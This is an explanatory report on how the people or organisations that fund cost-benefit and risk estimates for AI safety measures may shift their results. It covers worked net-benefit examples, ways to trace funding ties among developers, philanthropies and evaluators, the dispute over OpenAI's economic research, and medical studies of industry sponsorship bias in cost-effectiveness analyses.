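# Does the funder change the answer? Judging cost-benefit and risk estimates for AI safety measures

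## What these estimates contain and what a sponsorship effect is

An AI safety measure is a rule, test, technical safeguard or research programme meant to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. Measures cost money and can delay useful products, so governments, companies and donors ask analysts to estimate what a measure costs and how much risk it removes. Whoever pays the analysts often gains or loses depending on the answer. The payer may be a developer (a company that builds and releases AI models), a trade association, a philanthropy that wants more safety work, or a government. An analysis's sponsor is whoever supplies money, staff, computing power, data or access for it. Researchers in medicine have long studied how much sponsors shift results. The question is new in AI, and most of what follows about sponsors' influence is inference from other fields or from the structure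 of the estimates.

### Three kinds of estimate

Suppose a law required developers to have an outside laboratory test each advanced model for dangerous biological capabilities before release, at a cost of $2 billion a year in fees, staff time and delay.

A risk-reduction estimate covers only how much the law lowers the probability or size of a harm. For example, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put that risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and the law required DNA-synthesis firms to screen customers and orders, a reduction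 of 0.85 percentage points in the annual risk.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts a broader question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, and about 12% if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The survey did not specify those efforts, so the experts may have had different policies in mind, and it did not ask what the efforts would cost.

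A cost-effectiveness analysis adds the cost per unit of some outcome that is not money, such as a year of healthy life or a percentage point of risk removed. If the testing law lowers the annual probability of a deadly epidemic by 0.5 percentage points, it costs $4 billion per point. Analysts usually report an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), the extra cost of a measure divided by its extra effect, both relative to an alternative called the comparator. The ICER depends heavily on the comparator. If developers would have bought $1 billion of outside testing anyway, removing 0.4 points, the law would add $1 billion of cost for the last 0.1 points, and its ICER would be $10 billion per point.

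A cost-benefit analysis expresses both costs and benefits in money, so it can show whether to act at all, whereas a cost-effectiveness analysis can only rank ways of acting. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, stresses this difference. It interprets the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as calling only for regulators to choose the least costly means to their ends where damage could be catastrophic, not for cost-benefit analysis.

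### The net-benefit formula

The simplest cost-benefit analysis of a safety measure has one line:

net benefit = (reduction in probability of harm × size of harm) − cost

Suppose the harm is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, equates 12,000 expected deaths with roughly $100 billion, or about $8 million per death. At that rate the epidemic costs $800 billion. Suppose also that its probability is 1% a year without the law and that testing halves this. The expected harm avoided is then 0.005 × $800 billion = $4 billion a year. Subtracting the $2 billion cost of the law leaves a net benefit of $2 billion a year.

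Suppose instead that the tests miss most of what matters and lower the probability only from 1% to 0.9%, with every other input unchanged. The avoided harm falls to $0.8 billion, and the law's costs exceed its benefits by $1.2 billion a year.

| Reduction in annual probability | Expected harm avoided per year | Cost per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | −$1.2 billion |
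| 0.25 points | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| 0.5 points | $4 billion | $2 billion | +$2 billion |
| 0.85 points | $6.8 billion | $2 billion | +$4.8 billion |

On current evidence, the benefit of a test could fall on either side of the break-even point. Righetti's central estimate is that a lone attacker would have a 1.0% chance per year of starting an epidemic once AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and planning, if no further safeguards were in place. The 90% range is 0.15% to 13%. At 0.15%, even a perfect test would cost more than it saved, because eliminating the risk entirely is worth only $1.2 billion. At 13%, a test that removed a fiftieth of the risk would pay for itself.

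The range is so wide because such estimates combine several uncertain quantities, and small changes to each compound. Righetti combines six: how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. There is little data on several of these. They are mostly multiplied together, so an analyst who halves three of them, keeping each within its plausible range, cuts the answer to an eighth. Six experts and five superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave a median of 0.6% a year, which is not far from Righetti's own figure, but their ranges were also wide.

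Economic models of AI catastrophe vary as much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) tests rules for pacing AI development under ten assumptions about how productive safety research might be. Rules that set a minimum level of safety research lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the assumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario in which outside assessment and a government cap on risk together cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and describes those inputs as judgments, not estimates. A reader who saw only the 35-point drop in a policy brief might mistake it for a finding.

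An estimate also depends on how the harm is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The same panel's median probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. An analyst who multiplies the probability of the smaller event by the damage from the larger one can make almost any measure look worthwhile.

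### What counts as a sponsorship effect

A sponsorship effect is the difference between the result an analysis gives under one sponsor and the result it would have given under another, with the same analyst, measure and question. Suppose a developer pays for an analysis of the testing law and the analyst reports a reduction of 0.1 points, but would have reported 0.4 if a safety-minded philanthropy had paid. The effect is 0.3 points, which turns a net gain of $1.2 billion a year into a net loss of the same size.

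Nobody can observe the 0.4 directly because the effect is counterfactual. Researchers can only estimate it indirectly, for instance by comparing many analyses with different funders. The definition also leaves open which figure is closer to the truth. A developer may provide data that no outsider has, which could both shift an estimate and make it more accurate. The Catalog of Bias entry *Industry Sponsorship bias* uses a narrower idea, a study's tendency to support the interests of its financial sponsor.

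A conflict of interest is a circumstance that can exist without affecting the result. *Interpreting evidence in general practice*, a guide for family doctors, describes sponsorship itself as a conflict of interest, one that creates conditions in which bias may arise. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), for example, has authors from the developers Cohere and Mistral AI as well as from academia. It judged existing studies of AI and biological risk to be nascent, often speculative or limited in method. That conclusion suits developers, but a reviewer with no stake might also have reached it in December 2024.

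A sponsorship effect can occur without fraud, meaning without anyone inventing or falsifying results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from social media. In research it published on the benefits of its platform for well-being, Meta accepted results with a p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) below 0.1, a lenient threshold. In a joint project on the 2020 US election, Meta and academics applied stricter corrections to possible harms. They found that leaving the platform lowered votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a raw p-value of 0.015. Correction raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the 0.1 threshold used for benefits. Each standard is defensible on its own, so outsiders find this sort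 of influence hard to prove.

An honest error is one that would have happened whoever paid for the estimate. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The forecasters were badly wrong, but their error can be explained without appealing to the funder's interests.

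Selection is the hardest to separate. A sponsor can choose analysts who already agree with it and then leave them alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection" and cite heart research, where drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to find anti-arrhythmic drugs safe and effective. On AI, sponsors can choose from analysts with an unusually wide range of views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find what divided them, but neither moved much towards the other. Reading about AI safety does not seem to change people's views much either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and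 P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles on the subject became only slightly more concerned, too little for the survey to establish an effect.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models whether society should build AI that would transform economic growth. Under its baseline assumptions, and if the danger is a single risk of extinction at the moment AI takes over, society should go ahead only if that risk is below 0.28%. The sceptics' estimate is below that threshold, and the concerned experts' estimate is far above it. The estimates and the threshold concern slightly different events, but a sponsor who chose the panel would have more or less determined the conclusion without asking anyone to change an estimate.

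Sponsors also choose which measures to have analysed. A philanthropy that screens a hundred proposals and pays for analyses of the ten most promising will get favourable results, but those ten would have had the same results whoever paid. If analyses with one type of sponsor are more favourable on average, the gap may therefore combine a true sponsorship effect, the choice of friendly analysts and the choice of better measures, in unknown proportions.

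### Who pays, and which way each would push

In medicine, the direction of a sponsor's interest is often clear, because makers of competing treatments fund studies of the same comparison. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* found that conclusions were 5.9 times as likely to favour a treatment when its maker sponsored the study as when the comparator's maker did. AI has few such matched rivals, so the directions given below are inferred from who stands to gain, and nobody has measured them.

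Developers are the least predictable. When a developer publishes a risk report on a model it wants to release, it gains from a low estimate of that model's risk. If it opposes the testing law, it gains from a high estimate of the law's cost and a low estimate of how much the law reduces risk. But a large developer may want the law, because testing would take a larger share of smaller competitors' revenue. If outside tests cost $20 million a model, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on testing one model, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company could then gain from a high estimate of the risk from AI in general, as long as the estimate for its own well-guarded models stays low.

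*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) mostly warns of companies playing down risks, but it also raises the cynical interpretation that industry leaders may overstate the danger so that regulators turn to them for guidance and leave them more control over their own oversight. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes a related complaint in trade, where critics of precautionary rules have said that such rules serve as protectionism. Developer funding is therefore little guide to the direction of any bias until one knows which figure is at issue and which decision depends on it.

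Trade associations represent many companies, and their members agree most easily that a new obligation is expensive. Their estimates are therefore likely to show high costs and little or no benefit. However, an association dominated by large firms might tolerate a rule that mainly hurts small ones.

Philanthropies that fund safety work lean the opposite way, towards high baseline risk, large reductions and a low cost per point, and they also have grants to justify. Their stake is usually conviction rather than profit, but that does not make it easier to handle. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which is about outside bodies that would check AI systems, argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, while political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

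Interests differ within and between governments. An agency that has proposed the testing law needs an estimate that shows benefits above costs, while a ministry courting data-centre investment would prefer one that shows costs above benefits. A government with a leading developer in its country may want strict rules for foreign models and light rules for domestic ones.

### The direct evidence in AI

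Researchers have not yet measured a sponsorship effect in AI. The nearest evidence compares experts by where they work. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers in industry and in academia gave the same median probability of human extinction from AI, 5%. Industry respondents gave a slightly higher median probability of an "extremely good" long-run outcome, 12.75% against 10% for academics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) likewise reports no systematic differences between the industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals on its standing panel of AI experts. These results count against the idea that people in industry believe the risk is lower. But the surveys don't test what happens when a company commissions a report, chooses its author and can decide whether to publish it.

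Other work measures coverage, attention or reputation. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources that appeared afterwards, most of them from third parties. They found the developers' reporting on social impacts sparse and often superficial. The study concerns which topics developers report on and contains no risk estimates to compare. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) tracks citations, which measure a paper's reach rather than the direction of its conclusions. Several of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but those doubts are only perceptions. In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* still listed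 when, why and how independent evaluators can be swayed as a question for further research.

Medicine has a registry of published cost-effectiveness analyses that lets researchers compare results by funder, but no comparable registry of AI safety estimates appears to exist. Journals that publish research on technology do not usually require researchers to register studies in advance, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, so an abandoned study may leave no public trace. Nobody can yet count how many developer-funded estimates favoured the developer, or how many estimates sponsors of any kind paid for but did not publish.

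## Finding out who paid and what the payer controlled

AI safety estimates have no registry, so readers must trace by hand who supported one. They also need to know what the supporter controlled. A company that supplied the data and approved the final text had many chances to steer the analysis. A foundation that paid a fixed sum and first saw the result in print had little chance to do so, although it may have picked an analyst whose answer it could guess.

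### Tracing the support

The first place to look is the funding and competing-interest statements, usually at the end of a paper or the front of a report. A statement that names a sponsor is useful, but one that declares no conflict is weak evidence that none exists. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counted an article as tied to industry if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their employees. It found that 49% of the articles had a tie, but only 20% showed one anywhere in the text. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

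The 49% includes articles that no company paid for. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and an article about Twitter would count if one author had recently written a paper with a Google employee. The count also misses some funding. When the researchers compared public records with journal editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Authors' CVs are therefore worth reading even when a paper's statement looks complete.

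Some venues don't require a conflict-of-interest statement. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conferences on language processing, had no such requirement in its code of ethics when Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) studied its papers in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one author at a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. In philosophy, more than 150 people have signed an open letter asking journals to require disclosure of ties to AI companies. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on the letter, supports the request but argues that charitable foundations steer research too, mainly citing the Mellon Foundation's dominance of humanities funding. Readers therefore have as much reason to look for grants from philanthropies as for grants from companies.

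The next step is to look up each author's employers and shareholdings. An author with a university post may also work for an AI company. OpenAI lists professors at Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School as its economists in residence, and doctoral students at MIT, Berkeley and Harvard as visiting researchers. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind hire from universities in a similar way, and that total pay for senior researchers at AI companies reaches $925,000 a year. Shareholdings are harder to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list stock, consulting, board seats and unrestricted gifts among the ties they could not identify from their public data, so a reader may have to ask the author about them.

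Funding statements often omit support in kind (computing credits, early access to models, private data) because no money changes hands. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, has taken no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models). In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that several developers also gave it free access for research not tied to any particular evaluation. An outside group that had to buy the same access might not be able to afford the work.

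When a think tank or non-profit publishes the estimate, the reader needs to identify its parent organisation, board and donors. Tax filings give totals but don't always name the donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay on AI safety funding, reports that the annual revenue of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The filing does not identify the donors who stopped giving. Searching grantmakers' records is often easier. The essay found about $25 million in past grants to Redwood in the database of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

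The last step is to find out who funds the funder. The UK government's AI Security Institute created The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research, and OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million. A researcher with a grant from the fund could truthfully name a government programme as the sponsor without mentioning OpenAI. Readers can also infer too much from such a link. METR names the AI Security Institute among its supporters, but OpenAI's grant went to The Alignment Project, and nothing suggests that any of it reached METR.

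### An industry chain and a philanthropic chain

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a report that put the cost of the EU's proposed AI Act at €31 billion over five years. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) reported that the center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank whose board then included government-affairs or policy staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Oracle and Qualcomm. These staff therefore helped govern the organisation behind the estimate.

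Although the article is openly hostile to the report, it names no donor or amount and gives no sign that board members chose the question or read a draft. ITIF is also a think tank, not a trade association. The evidence therefore supports the claim that technology companies' staff sat on the publisher's board, but not that technology companies paid for the estimate. To find out whether they did, a reader would need a list of ITIF's 2021 donors, with amounts, and the terms on which the center produced the report.

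For philanthropic funding, the amounts paid are better documented. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Apollo Research*, lists $1,535,480 in June 2023 to start Apollo Research, which builds safety tests for AI models. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support. *Funders*, a list published by Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress and builds benchmarks, shows nine grants from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) from June 2022 to October 2026. They total $47.8 million, roughly 95% of the donations for which Epoch gives amounts.

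The evidence linking Open Philanthropy to the AI developer Anthropic comes from a commentary essay, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The essay also reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021, is an observer on its board and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Epoch's list also includes a $600,000 donation from Tallinn in January 2025.

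The essay uses some numbers carelessly, giving $336 million as both the grantmaker's spending on AI safety since 2017 and its spending on all causes since 2011. It treats influence more carefully. It reports finding no evidence that Karnofsky's job had affected a grant, and it notes that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times but still ranks the company first.

If these ties did shift estimates, they would probably make evaluators more alarmed about the industry and more lenient towards Anthropic, and an evaluator could be both at once. So a reader should compare how the evaluator treats Anthropic and its competitors on the same test, because the overall level of alarm would reveal little about bias.

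METR, which evaluates AI models, has responded to concerns about its independence by taking no money from AI companies and refusing donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It has spread its funding across many donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and it promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove in its assessments of companies. These policies do less to address METR's reliance on developers for access to their models. Developers grant that access voluntarily, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that a critical finding could put future access at risk.

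Epoch AI accepts work from AI developers. It lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including developing FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with OpenAI. The list omits some engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI also holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and when choosing partners it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. An outsider would need to read the contracts to verify that independence.

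### Who controlled the analysis

Once the payers are known, four questions help to grade how much influence each one had. The table applies them to the OpenAI Economic Research Exchange, a programme that pays outside economists to study AI's effects using OpenAI's data. The programme's terms come from the request for proposals that OpenAI (2026) issued in June.

| Question | Payer has little control | Payer has much control | OpenAI's Exchange |
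|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | The analyst | The payer | OpenAI lists priority questions; researchers propose projects and may go beyond the list |
| Who held the data? | Anyone can obtain them | The payer decides what the analyst sees | OpenAI approves access, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Who saw drafts? | No interested party | The payer, with power to demand changes | Researchers share interim findings with OpenAI |
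| Who could stop publication? | Nobody | The payer | Researchers publish through an agreed OpenAI review path; the terms leave open whether OpenAI can refuse |

A six-month project would bring $70,000, made up of a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant. OpenAI states that researchers keep their independence in study design and analysis, and that it coordinates publication to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Accuracy, privacy and legal compliance are ordinary conditions for using private data, but "appropriate context" could cover anything from a missing caveat to a headline OpenAI dislikes. OpenAI's control over publication therefore depends largely on the contract each researcher signs.

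Choosing the question includes choosing what to measure. In their 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Twitter study of crowd-sourced fact-checks, which found that users engaged less with a misleading post once it carried a note. The study measured engagement only after the note appeared, which was after most of the sharing had happened. A measure of total sharing would have made the notes look much less effective.

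The power to stop publication deserves the most weight, because a payer can use it without altering any numbers. The testing law from the previous section costs $2 billion a year and yields $8 billion in avoided harm for each percentage point it takes off the annual risk of an epidemic. Suppose a company commissions ten honest analyses of the law, which estimate reductions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points, with two analyses at each value. The average is 0.3 points, which gives a net benefit of $0.4 billion a year. If the company releases only the four lowest estimates, the published average falls to 0.15 points and the law appears to lose $0.8 billion a year.

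This kind of selection may explain why Facebook employees published a paper showing a large drop in hate speech after the platform banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that hate speech had peaked on all platforms during the protests of 2020 and was falling anyway. They know of no Facebook publication about a failed intervention, although the company has presumably tried many interventions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many Facebook tried before it published this result.

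### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

When a developer's own staff do the research, the answer to all four questions is usually the developer. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), drawing on WIRED's reporting, recounts that he described the team in a farewell message as torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team left. Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred favourable findings.

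OpenAI denied suppressing research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was also responsible for outcomes because it was an actor in the world and not just a research institution. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024 after leading policy research, had made a similar complaint earlier, saying that it was hard to publish on every topic he considered important. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic research under the chief economist.

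Nobody has produced a withheld paper or figure, so the case shows a dispute about control but not what effect any control had. Friedlander's reply does not settle the dispute, because a larger team can still publish selectively. The evidence against Meta is firmer. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta staff gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children, and Meta answered that any deletions protected minors' privacy. Outsiders can at least compare those documents with what Meta published.

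OpenAI has continued to publish research on jobs. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs and identifies some that face a risk of automation. It also argues that an occupation won't necessarily disappear because AI can do its tasks, and that early evidence shows no simple pattern of displacement. That may well be right, but OpenAI could have released this paper whether it publishes freely or selectively. A dated list of the projects the team began and what happened to each would show which it does. A careful reader would also note that Cunningham, the critic, has since joined METR's technical staff (METR, *Tom Cunningham*).

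### Topics, citations and conclusions

Several studies have measured how topics and citations in technology research vary with industry support, but none tests whether differently funded teams reach different conclusions on the same question.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* sorts 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders named in their acknowledgements, which gives a lower bound on industry funding. Companies funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding.

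The study's main comparison is weaker evidence than those medians. It reports high citation rates for 12% of industry-funded papers, 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so the threshold for "high" differed by group. It was 570 citations for industry-funded papers, 893 for papers with other funding and 380 for unfunded ones. The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and treats it as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

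Its evidence on insularity and topics is also modest. Industry-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than other papers cite them on average, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favour their own group even more. Industry-funded papers cite more linguistics, while those with public or non-profit funding lean towards theory. These differences may reflect what companies need for their products.

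Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) study AI safety more directly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They took 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for papers with authors from several institutions. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while the universities did more on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

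The study's main criticism is that companies neglect the risks of AI in everyday use. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found such risks in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. That gap is small and varies by subject. Misinformation and related abuses appear in about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers, but false or inaccurate output appears in 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers, perhaps because customers complain about errors. Strauss and colleagues also have funders, namely the Omidyar Network, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Their project exists to address harm from AI's "unrestrained commercialization", and a finding that companies neglect commercial risks suits that purpose.

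The social media study found a sharper difference in topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped 295 articles into five clusters by the sources they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, where harm from a platform's design would be most likely to show up. Articles with industry ties also drew about twice as much attention as others in citations, news coverage and policy documents.

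Companies may have drawn researchers towards users' behaviour and away from company products, or they may have backed researchers who already studied users. The data can't distinguish these explanations, but the second is plausible because 10% of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Company influence may also extend to editors. Those with recent company ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles disclosed those ties.

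## How far funding shifts cost-effectiveness results in medicine

Economists have published thousands of cost-effectiveness analyses in medicine, partly because many countries require a drug's maker to submit one before insurers or the health service will cover it. Many measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state that people value at 70% of full health counts as 0.7. Researchers can then compare a cancer drug with a vaccine by their incremental cost-effectiveness ratios (ICERs), the extra cost per QALY gained. The Tufts Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Registry holds more than 10,000 analyses from medical journals and lists the sponsor, disease, methods and results of each.

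### The registry study

*Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compares 8,192 analyses from the registry, published between 1976 and 2021. Drug, device or biotechnology companies fully or partly funded 2,437 of them (29.7%). The rest had another kind of sponsor, had none or did not name one. The comparison group may therefore include analyses with undisclosed company funding, which would make the measured gap too small.

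Among the company-sponsored analyses, 78.1% reported an ICER below $50,000 per QALY, a common threshold for good value, compared with 65.4% of the others. After adjusting for disease, region, date, methods and a quality score, Xie and Zhou obtained an odds ratio of 2.06 at this threshold, 2.95 at $100,000 and 3.34 at $150,000.

Company-sponsored analyses were about a fifth more likely than the others to report an ICER below $50,000 (78.1% against 65.4%). The adjusted odds ratio of 2.06 doesn't mean they were twice as likely, because the odds of a result are the share of analyses that have it divided by the share that don't. The odds were 78.1 / 21.9, or about 3.6, for company-sponsored analyses and 65.4 / 34.6, or about 1.9, for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives a raw odds ratio of about 1.9, close to the adjusted one.

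The odds ratio and the ratio of pass rates differ more at higher thresholds, because most analyses pass. At $150,000, 7.3% of company-sponsored analyses failed, compared with 19.2% of the others. Failures include treatments that cost more and did less good than the alternative. The raw odds ratio is about 3.0, while the ratio of pass rates falls to 1.15. Someone who wanted to make the gap sound large could also correctly say that failures were 2.6 times as common without company sponsorship.

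The size of the ICER is more useful to a reader judging a single estimate than its position relative to a threshold. In the 5,877 analyses where the new treatment was both more effective and more expensive than the comparator, company-sponsored ICERs were 33% lower than the others after the same adjustments (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%).

### Where the gap appears

The gap varied widely. The counts below are for the odds ratios, and the last column includes only analyses in which the treatment was both more effective and more expensive.

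| Analyses | Number | Odds ratio, ICER below $50,000 | ICER with company sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 7,332 | 2.16 | 35% lower |
| Trial-based | 860 | 1.12 (not significant) | 12% higher (not significant) |
| Quality score 0 to 3 | 837 | 0.87 (not significant) | 35% higher (not significant) |
| Quality score above 3, up to 5 | 4,827 | 2.29 | 35% lower |
| Quality score above 5, up to 7 | 2,528 | 2.04 | 38% lower |
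| Drugs | 3,808 | 2.33 | 42% lower |
| Other treatments | 4,384 | 1.62 | 11% lower (not significant) |

The difference between model-based and trial-based analyses bears most directly on AI. A trial-based analysis takes costs and health effects from the patients in a clinical trial, whose investigators have usually had to register their plans in advance. A model-based analysis combines figures from many sources and projects them, often over patients' whole lives. The analyst has to decide which trial to take the drug's effect from, how long the effect lasts after the trial ends, how much a year with the disease is worth, what a hospital stay costs and which rival treatment to compare. Published figures usually support several answers to each question. Xie and Zhou cite two earlier studies in which company-sponsored analyses tended to use inputs that favoured the product.

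Small choices like these can produce the whole 33% gap. If five inputs multiply together and the analyst picks a value for each that lowers the ICER by 8%, the ICER falls to 0.92^5, or about 66%, of what it would have been. A reviewer who checked the inputs one at a time might not object to any of them.

Analyses that scored well for methods and reporting showed the gap as clearly as the rest. Company-sponsored analyses scored better on average, with 36.2% of them above 5, compared with 28.6% of the others. Haslam, Tuia and Prasad (2023), in *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals*, found something similar in 93 meta-analyses, which pooled the results of earlier studies and did not concern costs. The odds of a favourable conclusion were 3.93 times as high when the study or an author had money from a company that stood to benefit, but measured quality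 did not differ. The confidence interval for that odds ratio is wide, from 1.27 to 13.71, because there were so few studies. Still, a tidy, well-documented model is weak evidence that its sponsor had no effect, and so is following the reporting checklists that many journals endorse.

Langley, Belsey and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, draw a much more radical conclusion from the registry study. They argue that nobody can check a lifetime projection against events, that an analyst can defend almost any set of assumptions, and that a published threshold lets a company aim for a result just below it. They would abandon lifetime models and accept only claims that can be tested within a short time. Health services would then have no estimate of a drug's long-term value, which they need to set a price. But their point that analysts without company money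 also choose assumptions is hard to answer. It means that the 33% is the difference between two groups of analysts, and neither group's average is known to be right.

### Statins and cancer treatment

Catalá-López, Sanfélix-Gimeno and colleagues (2013), in *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, examined 75 analyses of cholesterol-lowering statins. Some analyses reached separate conclusions for people with and without heart disease, giving 89 conclusions in all. None of the 54 company-sponsored conclusions was neutral or unfavourable, but 13 of the other 35 were.

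Almost all of the difference came from primary prevention, the treatment of people with no sign of heart disease yet. In this group, 11 of the 19 conclusions without company sponsorship were neutral or unfavourable, compared with none of the 24 with it. For patients who already had heart disease, the counts were 2 of 16 and none of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors broadly agree that statins help these patients, so analysts have little scope to reach a different conclusion. In healthy people the benefit is small, and the result depends on assumptions about who takes the drug and for how long. The statin evidence suggests that sponsors have most influence where the underlying question is least settled, although the numbers are small.

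Hartmann, Knoth and colleagues (2003), in *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations*, compared 44 company-sponsored cancer studies with 106 sponsored by non-profits. The company-sponsored studies were 1.86 times as likely to reach a positive conclusion about costs.

But the two groups of sponsors asked different questions. Companies were 3.45 times as likely to study drugs and almost never studied screening. They were also 2.56 times as likely to use cost-minimisation analysis, which assumes two treatments are equally good and identifies the cheaper one. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this analysis may tend to produce positive conclusions. So part of the 1.86 may come from the choice of question, which a sponsor can make without changing the calculation.

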